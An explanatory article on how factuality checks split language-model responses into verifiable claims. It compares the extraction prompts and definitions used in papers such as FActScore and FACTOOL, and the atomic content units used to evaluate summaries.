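# Extracting verifiable claims from language model responses by prompting, and how the definition of a claim changes across tasks

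## What is a claim, and why split a response into claims?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. This process does not guarantee that the text is true, so developers and researchers test the output for factual errors. When the output is several paragraphs long, most methods first turn it into a list of short statements, or claims, and then check each one. The first step is called claim extraction, and it is usually done by a language model following a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language. Whoever writes the prompt has to decide what counts as a claim. That decision differs between an encyclopedic answer, a summary, a computer program and a calculation, and it determines which errors the check can catch.

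Suppose a model tells a tourist, "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris and opened in 1889. It rises to about 330 metres and has four levels open to visitors. No monument in Europe is more beautiful." The tower has three such levels, so the answer as a whole is false. An answer that put the tower in Lyon, dated it to 1920 and halved its height would also be false. Labelling both answers "false" doesn't show which is more accurate or which parts the tourist should distrust. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two generated biographies. A reliable source supports 66.7% of the pieces of information in one and 10.0% in the other, yet a method that requires support for every piece gives both a score of zero.

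Checking a response sentence by sentence is often too coarse, because one sentence can contain both correct and incorrect information. In the example, the second sentence gives the right height but the wrong number of levels. Such mixtures are common. Min and colleagues found supported and unsupported information together in 40% of sentences in biographies written by the 2023 version of ChatGPT. A third verdict, "partly supported", could cover these sentences, but they object that its meaning is subjective, so human judges may well disagree about when to use it. This is why researchers split responses into units smaller than a sentence.

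### The extract-then-verify procedure

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) calls the common procedure "decompose-then-verify". An extractor reads the response and lists its claims. From the answer above, it would list four claims: the Eiffel Tower stands in Paris, it opened in 1889, it is about 330 metres tall, and it has four levels open to visitors. It would leave out the remark about beauty, since no evidence could settle it. A checker then looks for evidence on each claim, perhaps in an encyclopedia, on the web, or in the pages the response cites. A judge, human or machine, compares each claim with the evidence and gives a verdict, and a last step combines the verdicts into a score.

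The usual score is factual precision, the share of extracted claims that the evidence supports. For a response *y*, let *A<sub>y</sub>* be the list of claims in it and *C* the source of evidence. The formula in *FActScore* is then, in slightly different notation:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not, so *f* is the fraction of claims that the source supports. The Eiffel Tower answer scores 3/4. A model's score is the average of *f* over its responses, excluding those where it declined to answer.

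The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that passages in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Equal weight is plainly a simplification, because a wrong count of visitor levels lowers the model's score by the same amount as a wrong city.

The score also measures agreement with a chosen source, which is not the same as truth. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) applied the procedure to the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. It split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages that the summary cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted or conflicted with 4.1%. For the other 7.0%, the page text that the researchers could retrieve did not address the matter, and some of those claims may well be true. The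 11.0% is therefore a fair measure of how often the citations fail to support the claims, but it would be too high as an error rate, by an unknown amount.

### The basic terms

A *claim* is the unit that a factuality check judges true or false, such as "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889". *FACTOOL* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) treats a snippet of code or a single calculation as one claim, so a claim need not be a sentence. A statement is *verifiable* if evidence could show it to be true or false. The statement about the tower's opening date is verifiable, but a statement that the tower's beauty is unmatched is not.

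An *atomic* claim states one piece of information, and the extractor is not meant to split it further. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which is not atomic because it contains one claim about each state. They also point out that splitting has no natural end. From the claim about California, one could still derive "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Where to stop is a convention that has to be written down.

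*Granularity* is the size of the claims, and it can change the same answer's precision. The Eiffel Tower answer has a precision of 1/2 if we judge it by whole sentences, leaving out the opinion, and 3/4 if we judge it by the four smaller claims.

A claim is *self-contained* if a reader can understand and check it without the surrounding text. "It rises to about 330 metres" becomes self-contained when the tower's name replaces "It". Such repairs are called decontextualization. Other missing context can be harder to spot. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", which makes sense alone, but in the original sentence Smith was speaking on a podcast about electric vehicles. A checker might find Smith opposing the regulation of something else and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence was accurate.

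One text *entails* another if the truth of the first makes the second true. The opening sentence of the example entails "The Eiffel Tower opened in the nineteenth century" but not "The Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in Paris". The second claim is also true, but an extractor that listed it would credit the model with something the model never wrote.

*Coverage* is the share of a response's verifiable content that the extracted claims capture. An extractor that listed only the city and the opening date would cover two of the four claims above, and precision would rise to 100% because the list would omit the one false claim. High precision can therefore come from a good response or from an extractor that leaves out false claims.

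### Older meanings of the word

Researchers looked for "claims" in text well before anyone checked language models this way, and they used the word in several senses. In argument mining, the branch of language processing that finds arguments in text, a claim is the point someone is arguing for. *What is the Essence of a Claim?* (Daxenberger, Eger and colleagues, 2017) quotes the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who called a claim an "assertion that deserves our attention", and cites Trudy Govier's more recent account, in which a claim is a disputed statement that we try to support with reasons. "The death penalty should be abandoned everywhere" is a claim in this sense, though looking up facts could not settle it. A crime statistic offered in support would normally be a premise, even if it is easy to check.

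Even within argument mining, the word "claim" was used loosely. Daxenberger and colleagues compared six datasets in which human annotators had marked the claims, and one of them read fifty claims from each. In a collection of short argumentative texts, about half the claims contained the word "should". In a collection of blog comments, the annotators had marked the single word "Bastard" as a claim. The share of sentences that contained a claim ranged from 5% to 30% across the datasets, though some of that spread must come from the texts themselves, since student essays argue more than web comments do. The differences between datasets hurt the performance of programs that were trained to find claims in one dataset and then tested on another. Daxenberger and colleagues concluded that the exact boundary of a claim "can be arbitrary", and that it depends on the subject, the style of the text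 and the purpose of the annotation.

Journalists, by contrast, can check only a few of the things a politician says in an evening, so they want the ones that matter. In *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates*, Hassan, Li and Tremayne (2015) sorted debate sentences into three groups. Some contain no factual claim ("But I think it's time to talk about the future"). Some contain a factual claim that nobody would bother to check ("Next Tuesday is Election Day"). The rest are check-worthy, meaning that the general public would want to know whether they are true ("He voted against the first Gulf War").

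The third tradition starts with claims that are already written. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of 185,445 claims for training and testing fact-checking programs. Annotators used Wikipedia sentences to write claims that each contained a single piece of information, then altered them so that some became false and others impossible to check. A typical false claim is "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." Other annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted, or lacking enough information for a verdict. The claims averaged about nine words and had no surrounding context, so the task did not involve deciding what to extract from a longer text. Extraction tries to turn a language model's response, which does not come in this form, into short, standalone claims like these.

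### Verifiable or worth checking?

Check-worthiness is the most appealing of these older ideas to carry over, because long responses contain a lot of trivia, but the standard objection is that it is subjective. In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) worked with Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and left importance out of their definition of a claim. They argued that importance changes with events (claims about the EU mattered far more in Britain after the 2016 referendum) and that weighing it is an editor's job. Full Fact had first defined a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked". This proved insufficient as the team collected more examples, so they replaced it with seven categories, including quantities, causes, laws and predictions. They did not count "I woke up at 7am today" as a claim, because no public evidence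 bears on it.

*AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) responds to the objection with a definition that much later work uses. It defines a fact as a statement that evidence can objectively show to be true or false, and a factual claim as a statement that explicitly presents such a fact. A statement that also expresses an opinion can still be a factual claim. "I believe Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" counts because the falsehood does the same harm without "I believe". *AFaCTA* treats a statement as verifiable if it has enough specific detail to guide a search for evidence. "MIT is a good university" has little such detail, but a sentence that places MIT among the best in a named ranking has plenty.

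They treat check-worthiness as separate from verifiability. They class Donald Trump's taste for well-done steak with ketchup as an unverifiable personal preference, but it may be worth a journalist's time because critics made it a political issue. A tweet reporting that Italy's prime minister had announced a national lockdown is easy to verify, but an earlier dataset had labelled it not worth checking. Check-worthiness is also subjective. A climate scientist may see no point in checking the claim that human-induced climate change is an immediate threat, while a sceptic may consider it the most important claim to check.

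Defining claims by verifiability instead of check-worthiness makes labeling somewhat more objective, though less than the argument suggests. When two experts applied the definition by Ni and colleagues to political speeches, their agreement before discussion was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most of their disputes were about whether something was verifiable. On tweets about COVID-19, agreement was 0.58. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Majer and Šnajder, 2024) lists figures for other datasets. Agreement on check-worthiness was only 0.47 and about 0.41 in two of them, but a third, also of COVID-19 tweets, had 0.7 for check-worthiness and 0.75 for factual claims. The datasets use different statistics, so the comparison is rough. The better reason to prefer verifiability is probably that check-worthiness changes with the news, while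 whether a sentence gives enough detail to check depends mostly on the sentence itself.

Metropolitansky and Larson adopt this definition, but papers still differ on what counts as a claim. The extraction prompt in *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial questions, covers only verifiable facts and excludes predictions, opinions and recommendations. The prompt in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) includes all three, as long as someone could support, contradict or discuss them. In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026), which studies political talk on Twitter, Chausson and Ross require a claim to make a point or take a stance, so "Trump is great" qualifies and "It's raining" does not. Suppose a response says that a company earned $2 billion last year, will probably double that, and is a good buy. It contains one claim under the *AgenticFinBench*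 definition and three under the one in *Characterizing Web Search*. Chausson and Ross's definition would probably keep the investment recommendation and exclude the earnings, even though the earnings are the easiest part to check.

### Errors that fall outside every claim

A check can find errors only in the statements it counts as claims. If the forecast of doubled earnings is baseless, a check limited to present facts will still give the response a perfect score.

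Checking claims also misses omissions, because an omitted fact leaves no statement to test. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision. It says she was excluded from the succession but never explains how she was restored to it and became queen. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore pairs precision with factual recall, the share of facts relevant to the question that the response includes. Measuring recall requires a list of facts from a source other than the response, and someone has to decide which facts belong on it.

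Responses that mislead without stating anything false are harder to deal with. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, acknowledges that a claim can be logically sound and still lead readers to infer more than the premises support. It also found no criterion in the literature it covers that guarantees that splitting a claim into atoms preserves its truth. For example, suppose a response says "The minister resigned because the audit found fraud", when the audit did find fraud but the minister resigned because of illness. An extractor might return "The minister resigned" and "The audit found fraud". Both claims are true, atomic, self-contained and entailed by the sentence, but they omit the false causal link. The prompt in *AgenticFinBench* guards against this particular loss by listing causal assertions as a separate kind of claim, which required anticipating the problem.

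## How does a written definition in a prompt extract claims?

Before researchers could prompt a model to extract claims, a new definition of a claim usually required them to write guidelines, pay annotators to mark examples and train a program on the result. In *FACTOOL*, Chern and colleagues argue that inconsistent definitions across tasks hinder both the evaluation of summaries and the detection of factual errors. They use a separate definition for each task, write it in ordinary language, put it in a prompt, and have a general-purpose model (ChatGPT, in their experiments) extract the claims.

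They give three reasons for working this way. First, a model that follows instructions well removes much of the cost of annotating data and training an extractor. Second, a written definition is easy to share and change, so anyone building a new dataset or system can supply a different text, and later researchers can start from it. Third, in a test, ChatGPT's claims came close to units that human annotators had written. The first two reasons depend on the third, because these benefits matter little if the model does not apply the definition as written.

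### One procedure, four definitions

Chern and colleagues describe the task using four terms. The *prompt* is the user's question or instruction, not the extraction prompt, and the *response* is the text a model generates from it. A *claim* is a statement inferred from the response, and a text in natural language defines how fine-grained it is. *Evidence* is any information that bears on the claim's truth. Most earlier researchers on factuality asked whether a trusted source supports a statement. Chern and colleagues ask more broadly whether evidence supports a claim under specific rules, so the rules of arithmetic or the behaviour of a Python library can take the place of an encyclopedia.

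They then define a claim for each of four tasks:

- In an answer to a question, a claim is one atomic fact, modelled on the atomic content units that annotators write to compare summaries.
- In generated code, it is a snippet inside a code block.
- In a mathematical solution, it is one arithmetic operation between known numbers, together with the answer given for it.
- In a literature review, it is one cited paper, recorded as a title, a year and a list of authors.

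Extracting claims under the code definition doesn't require a language model, because the markers around a code block show where the snippet begins and ends. The prompts for the other three tasks share much of their wording and differ mainly in how they define a claim.

Which claims a prompt extracts depends heavily on how it defines a claim. For example, suppose a model answers: "Python appeared in 1991, so it is 35 years old in 2026 (2026 − 1991 = 35). It is a pleasant language. To print its age, run print(2026 - 1991)."

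| Definition | Claims it takes | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Python appeared in 1991; Python is 35 years old in 2026 | The working in brackets, the opinion and the command |
| Arithmetic | 2026 − 1991 = 35 | Whether 1991 is the right year, the opinion, and the command, which contains a calculation but states no answer |
| Code | `print(2026 - 1991)`, if the answer sets it as a code block | Everything outside the snippet |

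Suppose the answer had put Python's first release in 1981 and carried the mistake through. The factual definition would yield two false claims, but the subtraction would still be correct (2026 − 1981 = 45) and the command would still run. If the answer had instead kept the correct year, 1991, but used a plus sign in the command, the command would print 4017, and only the code definition would include the error. A statement can also be false when the calculation behind it is correct. Subtracting 1991 from 2026 gives 35, but Python came out in February 1991, so in January 2026 it was still 34.

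None of the three definitions covers the inference from the release year to the age, marked by the word "so", and no single definition covers the whole answer. In the experiments by Chern and colleagues, each response belongs to one task, so a mixed answer like this would need three separate passes.

### The question-answering prompt, clause by clause

The prompt for extracting claims from answers to questions opens with a definition of a claim as "a statement that asserts something as true or false", with the condition that humans can verify it. This is meant to exclude questions, instructions and matters of taste, but only implicitly, because the prompt includes nothing about opinions or vague statements. Chern and colleagues list one claim from the experiments, "Fortune cookies are enjoyed by people all over the world", among the causes of wrong verdicts because readers can interpret it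 in different ways.

The next clause requires the model to extract every claim stated in the text. "Every" discourages the model from picking out only the main points, and "stated" discourages it from adding facts that it happens to know. (Their general definition, a statement *inferred* from the response, is looser.)

The model must then replace pronouns and other referring expressions with what they refer to. This is necessary because a model next turns each claim into two search queries, and a search for "He reaches the final" would find nothing useful.

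Each claim must also be self-contained and shorter than 15 words. The limit keeps the model from returning whole paragraphs as single claims, but it is a crude substitute for atomicity, because a short claim can still contain more than one fact. Metropolitansky and Larson's example of a non-atomic claim, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", has only nine words.

The prompt then gives two in-context examples. The first splits three sentences about a tennis tournament into seven claims, six of which form overlapping pairs. One claim is "Tomas Berdych defeated Gael Monfis 6-1, 6-4" (the example keeps the original misspelling of Monfils), and the next repeats it with "on Saturday" added. A wrong score makes both claims fail, while a wrong day makes only the second fail, so the main part of a fact counts twice. This weighting may be sensible, but it isn't in the instructions.

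The examples also break the prompt's written rules. One claim includes "On Saturday" without a date, so it is not self-contained. In the second example, a sentence about the dating app Tinder showing a user's last 34 photos yields the claim "Tinder only displays the last photos", which barely makes sense. The examples demonstrate a finer, more repetitive definition of a claim than the written one, and a model cannot follow both.

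The last part of the prompt sets the output format. The model must return a list in JSON, a machine-readable format, with each claim under the key "claim". Its output must start with a square bracket, and a sentence in capitals tells it not to add notes. An opening such as "Here are the claims" would stop the next program from reading the list. Even so, Chern and colleagues often received invalid JSON from the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had to rerun those samples. They expected the June versions to do better.

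Later prompts use different output formats. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee et al., 2026) studies when models should use tools such as web search, and scores long answers by their claims. Its extractor follows a formal schema that gives every claim an identifier, a type (such as numerical or historical) and the span of text it came from, so that a person can trace the claim back to the response. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong et al., 2026) extracts claims with a much smaller model, which writes them as plain numbered lines because that format leaves less room for error.

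Format errors in the extractor's output can lower a response's factuality score. Wu and colleagues assign a score of 0 when the extractor returns no claims, whether because the model refused, the answer was empty, or extraction still failed after retries. A correct answer with an unreadable claim list would therefore score the same as an answer in which every claim was false. Min and colleagues instead exclude responses in which the model declined to answer.

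The prompt by Chern and colleagues opens by stating that the text contains claims, which gives the model a reason to find one in "It is a pleasant language." It has no instruction for a text without claims. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the model first decide whether the text contains anything verifiable, and give it a fixed phrase to return if it does not. Their prompt defines a claim by three principles: it must be objectively verifiable, indivisible and explicit in meaning. The prompt has no worked examples or word limit.

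### Copying the response or completing it

In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) wrote their prompt to prevent the model from silently correcting errors when it extracts claims. The model must copy each claim exactly as written, even if it looks implausible or contradicts another, and the prompt includes the instruction "Do not fix, rephrase, or interpret claims." Without such a rule, if an answer dates the opening of the Eiffel Tower to 1899, the model may list the claim with the correct year, 1889, and the checker will then pass a statement that isn't in the answer.

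The same prompt also requires standalone sentences, but a sentence that begins with "It" cannot stand alone if it is copied exactly. Copying also discourages splitting a sentence into smaller claims. In the paper's worked example, a three-sentence summary yields three claims, each identical to its sentence. The first, "The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line", combines an approval, a sum and a purpose. This matters fairly little for Oukelmoun and colleagues, because their method flags a whole response as soon as the source contradicts one claim. It would matter more for a score based on the share of claims that are correct.

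The reason to change the wording is that a claim can lose context without it, as the claim about John Smith and government regulations did. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, from an answer about the price of gold. SAFE, an earlier method that extracts facts and checks them with Google Search, extracted the claim "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more". It left out the answer's condition, "if the demand for gold as jewelry were to disappear", which turned a hypothetical case into a forecast. With the condition restored, the claim is 20 words long, so the limit set by Chern and colleagues would exclude the accurate version and allow the misleading one.

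To see how common such losses are, four annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from two models' answers to 14 questions. They judged 12.68% of the facts incomplete. Of these, 51% had lost a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous name or concept, which resolving pronouns is meant to fix, and 6% were comparisons with one side missing. The sample is small (about 57 incomplete facts), so the exact shares are uncertain, but a prompt that only replaces pronouns would probably leave most of these faults uncorrected. The annotators also found about one missing fact per response, usually a relation of time or cause between statements, like the false causal link in the earlier example of the minister's resignation.

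Liu and colleagues repair the claims in a second pass. Three models check for incomplete claims and missing relations, then a model rewrites or adds claims. A single model agreed poorly with the annotators about which claims were faulty, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.33. They therefore treat a claim as faulty if any of the three models flags it, which catches 89% of the incomplete claims that humans found. This produces more false alarms, but they argue that a claim flagged by mistake can remain correct after rewriting. The two approaches disagree mainly on this assumption, because Oukelmoun and colleagues see every rewrite as another chance for the model to correct an error or add something of its own.

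Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, reuse the prompt by Liu and colleagues to build a Japanese benchmark. A model splits each sentence into atomic claims, resolves ambiguous references, and restores omitted relations of time, cause and comparison. It then adds background such as presuppositions, and finally checks that each claim is concrete and objectively verifiable, revising those that are not. Despite this check, human annotators found that 9.1% of the 1,913 claims could not be judged true or false, for instance because they were opinions. The benchmark normally applies this label only when all three annotators agree on it, so the figure is conservative. The extractor was Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might well leave fewer such claims.

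One could also leave the claims short and show the judge the whole response. Niwa and colleagues showed judges the original question and response along with the claim. All four open models became much less accurate, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed far less. One of the open models, LLM-jp-4, went from marking 54% of claims as supported to 93%, although it was told to judge only the claim and use the rest to resolve references. The claims already had their context restored, so the test measures how much the extra text hurts, but not how much it might help with claims that lack context. For weaker judges, at least, the result favours putting the context into the claim itself.

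The prompt in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle course. It tells the model to extract claims exactly as stated, even false ones, but to replace a pronoun with a full name if the response gives that name. Otherwise the pronoun stays, so the model has no reason to guess who "she" is. The same restriction could extend to conditions, with the extractor adding only words found elsewhere in the response. The prompt does not include this rule, but it would have saved the gold claim without bringing in outside knowledge.

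### Doubtful cases

Any definition leaves some unclear cases, and a prompt can specify whether the model should include them. The prompt by Wu and colleagues contains the line "Prefer recall over precision". Precision here means the share of extracted items that are real claims, not the share of claims that are true, so the model should include a doubtful claim rather than risk missing a real one. Their definition is correspondingly broad and covers any assertion that could be true or false.

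The effect depends on how the checker handles vague claims. Wu and colleagues instruct it to mark a claim as incorrect when uncertain, so "Python is a pleasant language" could be extracted as a doubtful claim and then counted as an error. They use the scores to compare answers written with and without a search tool. Because the same rule applies to both, some of the bias should cancel, but it would not if answers written with search contained fewer vague remarks.

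Oukelmoun and colleagues instead limit the list to four claims per sentence and ten per response, a total that three sentences can reach. Responses in the benchmark by Niwa and colleagues averaged 11.3 claims, so a limit of ten would leave claims out of many similar responses. The method flags a response if even one claim is contradicted, but it would miss an error in an eleventh claim.

Zhu and colleagues have the broadest list of what counts as a claim, including factual statements, calculations and their results, reasoning steps, logical inferences, causal claims and references to rules or principles. From the Python answer, their prompt should extract both the subtraction and the inference that the factual, arithmetic and code definitions all missed. This breadth suits their purpose of adding warnings to a model's explanation so that a reader can tell whether its final answer is right.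 A reasoning error matters as much to that reader as a wrong date. Their checker can return "not verifiable" as a third verdict, so a doubtful claim can be included without automatically being marked as an error.

Hedged statements are harder to extract claims from. Suppose an answer includes the statement "ginger may relieve nausea". If the extractor keeps "may", almost any evidence will support the claim. If it drops the word, the claim becomes stronger than the original statement. For words such as "may be" and "could be", Chen and colleagues tell the model to extract the underlying factual association if it can be traced to documentation, community consensus or reputable user reports. They exclude pure speculation that nobody has reported.

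This rule has two problems. Extracting the association seems to mean dropping the hedge, which conflicts with the instruction to extract claims exactly as stated. More seriously, to decide whether to list a hedged statement, the extractor must first determine whether it has support, which is the checker's job. If a model invents a possibility and hedges it with "may", the invention could go unchecked, because it has no documentation and so is never extracted as a claim. Li and colleagues avoid this by requiring extraction whether or not a claim is true, though their prompt gives no rule for hedges.

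The table compares the main choices in the seven prompts.

| Prompt | What counts as a claim | How to word it | Size or number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chern and colleagues | A true-or-false statement that humans can verify | Resolve pronouns and other references | Fewer than 15 words each |
| Li and colleagues | An objectively verifiable fact, not an opinion | A complete sentence with all references resolved | Indivisible |
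| Chen and colleagues | A fact one could look up, including documented hedged statements; no advice, code blocks or mathematical derivations | As stated, with names for pronouns where the response gives them | One piece of information each, as many as possible |
| Niwa and colleagues | A concrete, objectively verifiable statement | Restore references, relations and presuppositions | One proposition each |
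| Oukelmoun and colleagues | A "factual claim", with no further definition | Exactly as written | At most ten per response |
| Wu and colleagues | Any assertion that could be true or false, including doubtful ones | Add no new claims | Split compound sentences |
| Zhu and colleagues | Facts, calculations, inferences, causal claims and references to rules | Self-contained | No stated limit |

### When prompting gives way to training

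Prompting avoids human annotation, but a large model has to run on every response. This takes a lot of compute when the claims serve as a training signal and the system has to score thousands of responses. Li and colleagues, who train models to write more factual long answers, prompted a 72-billion-parameter model to produce 10,187 extraction examples, then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on them to use as the extractor. The smaller model's training data includes any departures the larger one made from the written definition. Changing the definition would also mean generating new data and training again, which gives up some of the flexibility that Chern and colleagues sought.

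Chen and colleagues go further and leave claim extraction out of their training method. A model compares the whole response with retrieved documents and gives a reward of 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. This is two to four times as fast as computing a reward by checking claims one by one. They still extract claims to evaluate the trained model's long answers, because they measure hallucination as the share of claims that are wrong.

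## What counts as a claim in a summary?

A summary can leave out something important or state something that the original document does not support. Researchers test for these faults separately because each test needs claims from a different text. To test inclusion, they list the facts that a good summary should contain, often by splitting up a summary written by a person, and look for each fact in the summary being tested. To test faithfulness, they split the summary being tested into claims and check whether the original document supports each one.

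Suppose a report says that the council voted to close a library in May and that residents will appeal, but doesn't name a court. The summary "The council voted to close a library" is faithful, but it omits the date and the appeal, which is a kind of recall error. A summary that included both but added that the residents would go to the High Court would be unfaithful, which is a kind of precision error.

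### Units from a human-written summary

The inclusion test is older than large language models. In the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, several people summarise the same material and annotators mark pieces of content, called summary content units, in those summaries. A unit's weight is the number of human summaries that express it, so a fact found in four summaries counts four times as much as a fact found in one. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units, divided by the highest total possible for that number of units. The weights measure importance without anyone having to judge it directly, but the method requires several human summaries of each source.

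LitePyramid (2019) later simplified the method by using short sentences that each contain a brief fact. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) made the units smaller still and called them atomic content units (ACUs). They look for atomic facts in a single human-written reference summary. An atomic fact is a piece of information that needs no further splitting to make human judgements unambiguous, and an ACU is one atomic fact plus the minimum of other information needed to understand it. They concede in a footnote that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible, and rely on guidelines to keep annotators consistent.

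In the first step, ACU writing, one of the researchers splits the reference summary into units. For each sentence, the writer makes one unit from the main clause, then one for each further fact, repeating only as much of the main clause as the new unit needs. This took two to five minutes per summary and about 150 hours in total. In the second step, ACU matching, crowd workers read a machine-written summary and mark each unit as present or absent. The units come from the reference, so the same list can be used to evaluate every new system.

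One of their references, for a report on a football match between Chelsea and Arsenal, ends with the sentence "Brazilian was taken off at half-time, with Didier Drogba replacing him." The main clause gives the unit "Oscar was taken off at half time", with the player's name filled in from an earlier sentence. The rest adds that Drogba replaced Oscar, and the word "Brazilian" gives Oscar's nationality. The table lists all nine units from the reference and compares them with a summary by BRIO, a 2022 summarisation model. BRIO's summary reported that Oscar collided with the Arsenal goalkeeper David Ospina in the 16th minute, that the Brazilian went off at half-time with a possible concussion, and that the referee gave Chelsea no penalty.

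| Part of the reference | ACU | In BRIO's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Chelsea weren't awarded a penalty | Yes |
| | David Ospina clashed with Oscar | Yes |
| Second sentence | David Ospina clattered Oscar | Yes |
| | David Ospina plays for Arsenal | Yes |
| | David Ospina is a goalkeeper | Yes |
| | The clash occurred inside the box | No |
| Third sentence | Oscar is Brazilian | Yes |
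| | Oscar was taken off at half time | Yes |
| | Didier Drogba replaced Oscar | No |

If *A* is the list of units and *A<sub>s</sub>* the units found in summary *s*, the score is

$$f(s, A) = \frac{|A_s|}{|A|}$$

which here is 7/9, or about 0.78. The collision counts twice, because the reference mentions it in two sentences. Oscar's nationality counts as much as the missing penalty, since ACUs have no weights. The 16th minute and the concussion match no unit and have no effect, so BRIO would have scored the same if it had put the collision in the 60th minute.

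Extra text can raise this score but never lower it, so Liu and colleagues also use a version that penalises summaries longer than the reference:

$$\tilde f = e^{\min\left(0,\ \frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)} f(s, A)$$

Here |*s*| and |*r*| are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words, and α controls the penalty. They chose α for each dataset so that the score no longer correlated with length, which gave α = 2 for this kind of news. BRIO's summary has 44 words and the reference has 29, which reduces the score to about 0.60.

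The tennis claims in the prompt by Chern and colleagues overlap because both of its worked examples come from this dataset, where each additional ACU repeats part of the main clause.

### Why smaller units raised agreement

Liu and colleagues used the procedure to build RoSE, a dataset of about 21,800 ACUs and 22,000 annotated summaries from 28 systems. It covers news articles and chat conversations, 2,500 documents in total according to *PreSumm* (2025), which reuses the dataset to predict which documents are hard to summarise.

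Agreement on the matching step was about 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two annotators. Workers from the same pool also rated summaries of 100 of the news articles as a whole, from 1 to 5. Their agreement was only 0.27 when they rated similarity to the reference and 0.22 when they rated how well a summary captured the article's key points.

Someone matching an ACU only decides whether one fact is present, while someone giving an overall mark has to decide which facts matter, how much to deduct for each omission and what separates a 3 from a 4. The agreement of 0.27 is the fairest comparison because those workers also had the reference, although the change from a five-point scale to a yes-or-no answer may account for part of the difference. RealSumm, an earlier dataset that already used small content units, had an agreement of 0.66. Most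 of the gain therefore seems to come from using units at all rather than from making them smaller.

The 0.75 figure doesn't cover the writing step, since one person wrote the units for each reference. Liu and colleagues accept that writers may differ but argue that this should not bias comparisons, because every system is scored against the same list. Their argument is reasonable for ranking systems, but the scores still depend on the writer. For example, merging the two units about the collision would change BRIO's score from 7/9 to 6/8.

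In their overall marks, workers seem to have rewarded long summaries that read well, which is a worse problem than low agreement. Across systems, the marks for capturing an article's key points correlated at 0.93 with marks that workers gave without seeing the article, and at 0.88 with the summaries' length. In a further comparison of four models, workers gave GPT-3 the highest marks, although it had the lowest ACU score (0.27, against 0.43 for BRIO).

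That result also shows the main weakness of ACUs. They treat the reference as the standard for what matters, but workers liked the reference summaries least. In the football example, GPT-3's summary matched only three of the nine units, but it included something the reference omits and a reader might well want to know, that television pundits thought Chelsea deserved a penalty.

### Key facts from the source document

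The list of important facts can also come from the source document instead of a reference summary. *FineSurE* (2024) calls these key facts and defines a complete summary as one that includes them all. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a key fact as a short statement of one essential piece of information that names at most two or three entities. For its benchmark, MSumBench, a model drafted key facts from each document and kept those that fitted categories for that type of text, such as decisions and proposals for a meeting. Three models then voted on whether each fact was useful, accurate and in the right category.

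They compute three scores, which *UniSumEval* (2024) had already used:

- *Completeness* is the share of key facts that a reader can infer from the summary.
- *Conciseness* is the share of summary sentences that contain a key fact.
- *Faithfulness* is the share of summary sentences without a factual error.

Even within one benchmark, the unit counted as a claim depends on the question, and scores for different questions can differ widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was the most faithful in English at 89%, but its summaries covered only 53% of the key facts.

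Annotators agreed more on key facts (0.79) than on faithfulness (0.58). Matching a key fact means comparing two short statements, while judging faithfulness can mean searching a whole document. Both figures may be somewhat high, because the annotators saw a model's analysis before they decided. Using key facts also shifts the judgement about importance from the person who wrote the reference to the people who chose the categories and the models that applied them.

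### Faithful to the source, whether or not it is true

A summary's faithfulness is judged against its source document, so a true statement can be unfaithful. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell, which makes the summary "water is odorless" unfaithful, though true. A summary that repeats the passage's mistake would count as faithful. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes fact-checking, which compares a statement with all available knowledge, from consistency checking, which compares it with one document that may itself be wrong.

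A summary can also add true information that the source never mentions. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) found that much of the content that could not be inferred from the source was correct, and argues that it can give readers useful background. The paper therefore separates true additions from false ones. A news reader may find it useful to see a politician's full title added, but someone who relies on a summary of a contract needs to know that everything in the summary comes from the contract.

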